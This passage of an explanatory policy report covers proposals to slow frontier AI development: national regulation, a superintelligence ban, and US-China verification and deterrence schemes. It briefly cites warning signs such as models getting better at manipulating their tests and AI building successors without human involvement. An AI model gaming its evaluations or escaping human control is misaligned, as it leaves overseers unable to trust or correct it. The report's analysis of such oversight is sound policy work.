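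Amodei's November essay goes well beyond the October draft. He would let an agency stop training even when no danger is imminent, and he wants federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas. OpenAI's June plan would override state laws on the same frontier risks once a federal law was in place. Mowshowitz would accept federal control over matters such as deepfakes and child safety, but would let federal law replace state rules on frontier AI only on the specific points it already covered. Bill text is better evidence than an essay of what a company will accept, so the revised draft will be a useful test of Amodei's new position.

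### An outright ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

A ban does not require deciding how much risk is acceptable, but it must still define what is banned. Reason's article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. If so, the bill would be much more drastic than its title suggests. Supporters can reply that a ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, so it must cover some of the systems that lead to it.

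In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors without human involvement or understanding, but he points out that companies have used AI for years in small ways, such as writing code that filters training data. A ban on all AI help would stop this harmless work, while a ban on full automation might take effect only after people had lost most of their control. Amodei suggests using the waiting period to draw a line between the two.

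| Proposal | What triggers action | What it limits | Who can stop a model | Penalties | Smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A government decision, at the latest when AI automates software engineering | Compute, models used for research, or risk | The US government, using outside auditors | Possibly harsh ones for cheating on compute | Outside the rules, which cover frontier companies |
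| Amodei, November | A capability threshold passed without matching safeguards | Training, release and use in AI research | A qualified agency | Blocked training or release; liability remains | Exempt unless at or near the frontier |
| OpenAI, June | The planned release of a highly capable model | Release before testing | Only the developer | Enforceable, with no amounts given; liability remains | Exempt unless they build the most capable models |
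| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk above the damage or casualty limit | Release or use | A federal judge | A court order against the model | Outside its focus on frontier AI |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or a listed precursor trait | Development itself | Congress, by banning it in advance | The system becomes illegal | Covered if their systems have the listed traits |

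Penalties are the least developed part of most of these plans. New York's RAISE Act caps a first fine at $1 million, which would hardly trouble a company of Anthropic's size. The power to stop a training run is a stronger deterrent, because a regulator could use it to deny the company the lead it hoped to gain by cheating.

### Keeping officials and auditors honest

A government with the power to stop dangerous models could also use it for political reasons. The US government already has some of this power. Rasser (2026) recalls in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is another reason for concern.

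The proposals protect companies from abuse by officials in different ways. Anthropic's draft relies on a judge, while Amodei's November plan relies on a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The AI Futures Project argues that compute shares are the hardest rule to abuse, because the same percentage applies to every frontier company. An official could still take a bribe to overlook cheating, but the records would show that the company had broken the rule. With a risk ceiling, a biased official could claim that one company was more dangerous than another.

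The rules that give officials the least discretion also match the danger least closely. This is a reason to begin with compute shares while the government is inexperienced or distrusted, and to introduce a risk ceiling only once the assessors have earned some trust.

Companies might also influence the auditors. Under Anthropic's draft, AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator might still go easy on a company in order to be hired again. The government could better address this problem by funding evaluations through a levy on all frontier companies and assigning the evaluators itself. Evaluators might still favor a company they hoped to work for, so they would also need a waiting period before they could take a job there.

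The AI Futures Project recommends testing the rules before they become urgent, starting with a minimum share of compute for safety, set at 5 to 20 per cent. Companies could take part voluntarily, and the government could use the trial to vet auditors and decide what information they may see. Creating an agency that could compel audits may take an act of Congress. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the new Congress, Parekh reports, but it would need President Trump's signature.

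## Could rival states hold each other to a slowdown?

The AI Futures Project estimates that a slowdown by American companies alone would gain about a year at most before China caught up. A longer slowdown would need both countries to take part, and each would have to believe it could catch the other cheating in time to respond.

### When does cheating pay?

Suppose two countries agree to a slowdown lasting 36 months. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 points a month while both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races in secret gets *G* extra points a month until its rival finds out. From then on both race, so the cheater gets 1 point a month less than the agreement would have given it. If detection takes *T* months, cheating pays when

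*G* × *T* > 36 − *T*.

The agreement therefore holds only if detection takes less than 36/(1 + *G*) months. Sanctions can extend this limit, to 72/(2 + *G*) months if they take another point a month from the cheater.

| Monthly gain from secret racing | Detection deadline, no sanctions | Detection deadline, with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18 months | 24 months |
| 5 points | 6 months | 10 months |
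| 11 points | 3 months | 5.5 months |

No sanction helps if the cheater can win before anyone notices. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets its detection deadlines accordingly. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could turn either into a bomb within weeks. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

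How much a country gains by cheating depends on how much compute it can hide. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, so a secret project with 1 per cent of a country's usual research compute would advance at a tenth of full speed. If the agreement let declared companies advance at a quarter of full speed, the secret project would fall further behind them every month. Under a complete halt, it would gain about five weeks of full-speed progress each year. A halt therefore needs stricter inspection than a slowdown. Theft could change this result, since a secret project that copied the declared companies' work would start from their level.

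### What can inspectors see?

Large data centres are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye estimated the size of the Horinger site from satellite images alone, and power lines and substations give further clues. The method is imprecise, and it cannot show what the chips are computing.

Counting chips would begin with sales records and serial numbers, which inspectors could compare with what they found on site. A server at a known location can also check how far away a chip could be by timing its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the query is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Chips that have already disappeared are a bigger problem. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in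 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, their combined computing power would about equal what Horinger should reach in 2028.

Checking what chips are used for is harder. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could monitor or restrict the connections between them. But some modern training consists largely of a model generating answers, which looks much like serving customers. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes another method, in which the operator keeps records of its training and inspectors rerun parts of it. If 1 per cent of the recorded work broke the rules, a random sample of 300 pieces would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. A cheater would try to keep prohibited work out of the records, so inspectors would also have to account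 for every chip's time.

Neither country would want the other's inspectors to read its models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, proposes equipment that runs privacy-preserving computations. This equipment could confirm that a training run was within the limit without revealing the model.

Whistleblowers and spies can reveal what satellites miss, as the defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme did, but no one can count on them to come forward when needed. A Chinese engineer who talked to foreign inspectors might face prison, so an agreement would need to protect witnesses. When the UN Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq in 2002, it gave them the right to interview scientists outside the country.

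| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Location and rough size of large data centres | In use | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Chip records and site visits | How much compute each owner has | Possible now, if countries admit inspectors | Smuggled and older chips |
| Timed replies | Roughly where a chip is | Workable, given chips that resist tampering | Chips that never connect |
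| Checks on use | Whether chips are training a banned model | Mostly at the research stage | Secrecy, and training that resembles ordinary use |
| Whistleblowers and spying | Hidden sites and plans | In use | Slow and unpredictable |

### A halt, an inspectorate or a long slowdown

The strictest proposal would stop progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Members would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which would take about five years of continuous running to reach the cap. Members could impose sanctions on a suspected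 violator and eventually destroy its hardware.

Better algorithms would weaken the cap. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the cap in about four and a half years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. This research ban is the treaty's weakest part, because a few researchers can work on an idea without a data centre. MIRI's researchers accept that inspections could leak secrets and that a halt would hurt industry and financial markets, but they consider a race more dangerous.

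An inspection agency could instead allow development and set conditions on it. In 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adds an incentive borrowed from nuclear policy, where countries that accept inspections get help with civilian nuclear power. Under this proposal, countries that regulated frontier AI would share its benefits, and the United States and its allies would withhold chips from those that did not. A few countries could enforce this because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips.

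The nuclear model suits small countries better than it suits the United States and China. The IAEA's most thorough inspections are for countries without nuclear weapons. When the IAEA finds a violation, it reports to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. China also makes some of its own chips, and would probably not accept an agency that let American allies decide how many more it could buy.

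AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which tries to let equal powers hold each other to a slowdown. It presents the plan as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others check the results. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side would hold kill switches that could destroy the other's new compute if the deal failed. The two countries could also build new data centres where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

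The plan relies on an estimate that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The AI Futures Project expects a covert project using smuggled chips to fall behind declared projects.

Gan's model partly supports that expectation. If the hidden 1 per cent of compute all went into research, the covert project would advance at about a seventh of full speed. Plan A roughly spreads four years of progress over 14, so declared companies would average more than a quarter of full speed. But they could almost stop at times, probably when AI is most dangerous, and a covert project could catch up then.

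Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such a system still depends on trust. Each country would have to trust the other's first declaration of its compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes, and trust that inspections were not a cover for spying. The project's own assessment is that many essential systems do not exist yet. False alarms would also be dangerous. If each monthly inspection had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly finding a violation, each country would face about a one-in-five chance of a false accusation every year. A deal that punishes violations by destroying data centres needs a slow and careful way to confirm them, but there is less time for that when cheating is more valuable.

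### Sabotage, chips and warning signs

Katzke and Futerman feared that China would attack an American superintelligence project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the fear of such attacks could stop either country from attempting such a project, without a treaty or inspections. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs. It could then move to open attacks on power supplies and finally to missile strikes on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain these steps to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities.

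In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation join other critics in doubting that states could keep their rivalry stable by threatening to attack any country that seeks AI dominance. A bid for dominance is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack because no single event marks it, so a government could wait too long or strike over an ordinary training run. The plan also requires a country to attack a nuclear power first, on intelligence that may be wrong, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation.

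Sabotage might also achieve little. By Gan's formula, destroying a quarter of a country's research compute would slow its progress by only 13 per cent, and halving the pace would require destroying three-quarters. Corrupting a model during training might do more harm with less violence, but the victim could restart from a backup and hide its work better. The threat of sabotage seems more useful as an extra deterrent to breaking an agreement than as a substitute for an agreement.

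A state could also pressure its rival less violently, by threatening its supply of chips. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to restrict China's access to chips and then lift the restrictions in exchange for a slowdown on both sides.

That bargain is worth more to China the more it needs American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate of how much H200 exports could add to China's computing power suggests that the United States has a strong bargaining position. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own chip industry. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia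 Times (2026) say more restrictions would only speed up that effort. Any chips sold under the deal would also help China race if the deal collapsed, so the United States would want to release them gradually, into data centres that inspectors could visit.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a speed. These signs could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in compute. If a sign appeared and safeguards were not keeping up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman thinks verification can never be perfect. It only has to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the better choice, which is the same condition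 as in the worked example.

Wagman has worked on international efforts against money laundering, where countries review each other's rules and a shared list warns banks about those that fall short. Such a list can hurt a small economy badly, but would do much less to the United States or China. A jump in compute is much easier to see from outside a company than the other warning signs, which appear first inside it. One of those internal signs may already have appeared, given Anthropic's announcement about how much AI is speeding up its research, so negotiators would have to decide whether the slowdown took effect as soon as the pact began.

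| Design | What it limits | How others learn of a breach | What happens then | Why a country would join | What a secret project could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on superintelligence | Large training runs and some research | Chip registers and inspections | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | Fear of losing control | Slow gains, faster as algorithms improve |
| Inspection agency | Chip supply to countries that refuse the rules | Declarations and site visits | Loss of chips | Access to chips and AI's benefits | Whatever home-made or smuggled chips allow |
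| Plan A | The pace of AI until 2040 | Monitoring of nearly all compute | Destruction of compute added since the deal | A delay without losing ground if the deal fails | Little, unless declared companies nearly stop |
| Threatened sabotage | Attempts at dominance | Spying | Cyberattacks, then strikes | Nobody joins; each fears attack | Possibly victory, if spies miss it |
| Chips for a slowdown | The pace of AI in both countries | Needs a separate inspection system | New chip restrictions | Chips for China, a slower rival for America | More as China makes more of its own chips |
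| Agreed warning signs | Specified work once a sign appears | Compute data and evaluators | Penalties larger than the gain | Neither wants a catastrophe | Progress inside a company that hides the signs |

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first official talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office were planned for mid-September, with Bessent leading the American side (Chen, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two teams had met.

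Trump lowered expectations before his Washington summit with Xi, saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and adding that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The summit still produced a regular dialogue, with a session due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses the term AI.

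Bessent said before the November meeting that the United States and China would share testing methods and that either could warn the other directly about a serious incident (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would follow one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

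Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not discuss what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. The new promise would be hard to check, since *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that detailed rules for AI in weapons face severe political obstacles. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

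China's public position favours international rules more than the American one does. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. China may also want the talks for reasons other than safety. In earlier AI talks, Beijing was mainly trying to stabilise relations with Washington, while the Americans treated the talks as a matter of national security, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

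None of these agreements limits the pace of AI development. An incident channel could still help with a later deal, because officials who have exchanged warnings about real accidents would have a better idea of whose reports to believe. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, built on four principles set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

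1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute had told him current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help.

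The four principles include no speed limit or penalty. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead but needs the support of the United States and China. Xi has already asked for common standards, so Trump may be harder to persuade. Britain could still make progress on incident reports and testing standards, because the White House accord and the American state laws already include similar measures. A common definition of a serious incident would also give the United States and China something to report through their channel.

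### Is a deal in both countries' interest?

An agreement to slow down would make both the United States and China safer from a loss of control, and each would also benefit separately. The United States could slow down for longer without giving up its lead. China has much less computing power, so it would enter an all-out race at a disadvantage. An agreement would spare it that race and might also bring it chips.

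But the countries want different deals. An equal slowdown would preserve the American lead, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse that. Any American president would struggle to justify a deal that let China catch up, and Bessent calls the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Offering China chips, shared benefits or a say in the rules might compensate it for staying behind, but only if both governments fear losing control of AI enough to bargain seriously. Trump's public statements suggest that he is not worried enough to do so.

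### Could anyone enforce it?

Skeptics doubt that a slowdown could be enforced, because no higher authority can punish the United States or China. Each would have to punish the other itself, and it might decide that sanctions or an attack would do it more harm than ignoring a small violation. A cheater could then break the agreement in small steps, none serious enough for the other country to risk a crisis. Friedman adds that monitoring can detect a violation but cannot give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders and technology change.

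Better algorithms are the more serious long-term problem, because they let a hidden project do more with the same chips. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, which would make a permanent halt especially hard to enforce. A slowdown of a few years would be easier, because today's most capable models still depend on large data centres and companies that had declared their work would keep advancing.

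Enforcement does not have to be perfect. Each country mainly needs to know that it would notice the other cheating before the other gained a decisive lead, so that it could respond by resuming its own work. A threat to resume work is more believable than a threat to bomb a data centre, because the country already wants to do that work. The threat would fail if AI improved so quickly that a few months of cheating were enough to win.

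Whether rival states can hold each other to a slowdown may depend on how long an inspection system takes to build. Satellites and chip records are available now, but the equipment for checking what chips do without exposing secrets is not ready. If a takeoff lasted 18 months, governments that waited for one to begin might not have the equipment in time. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends research and policy changes now to reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements. The two governments could test such equipment together in a single data centre before either agreed to slow down.
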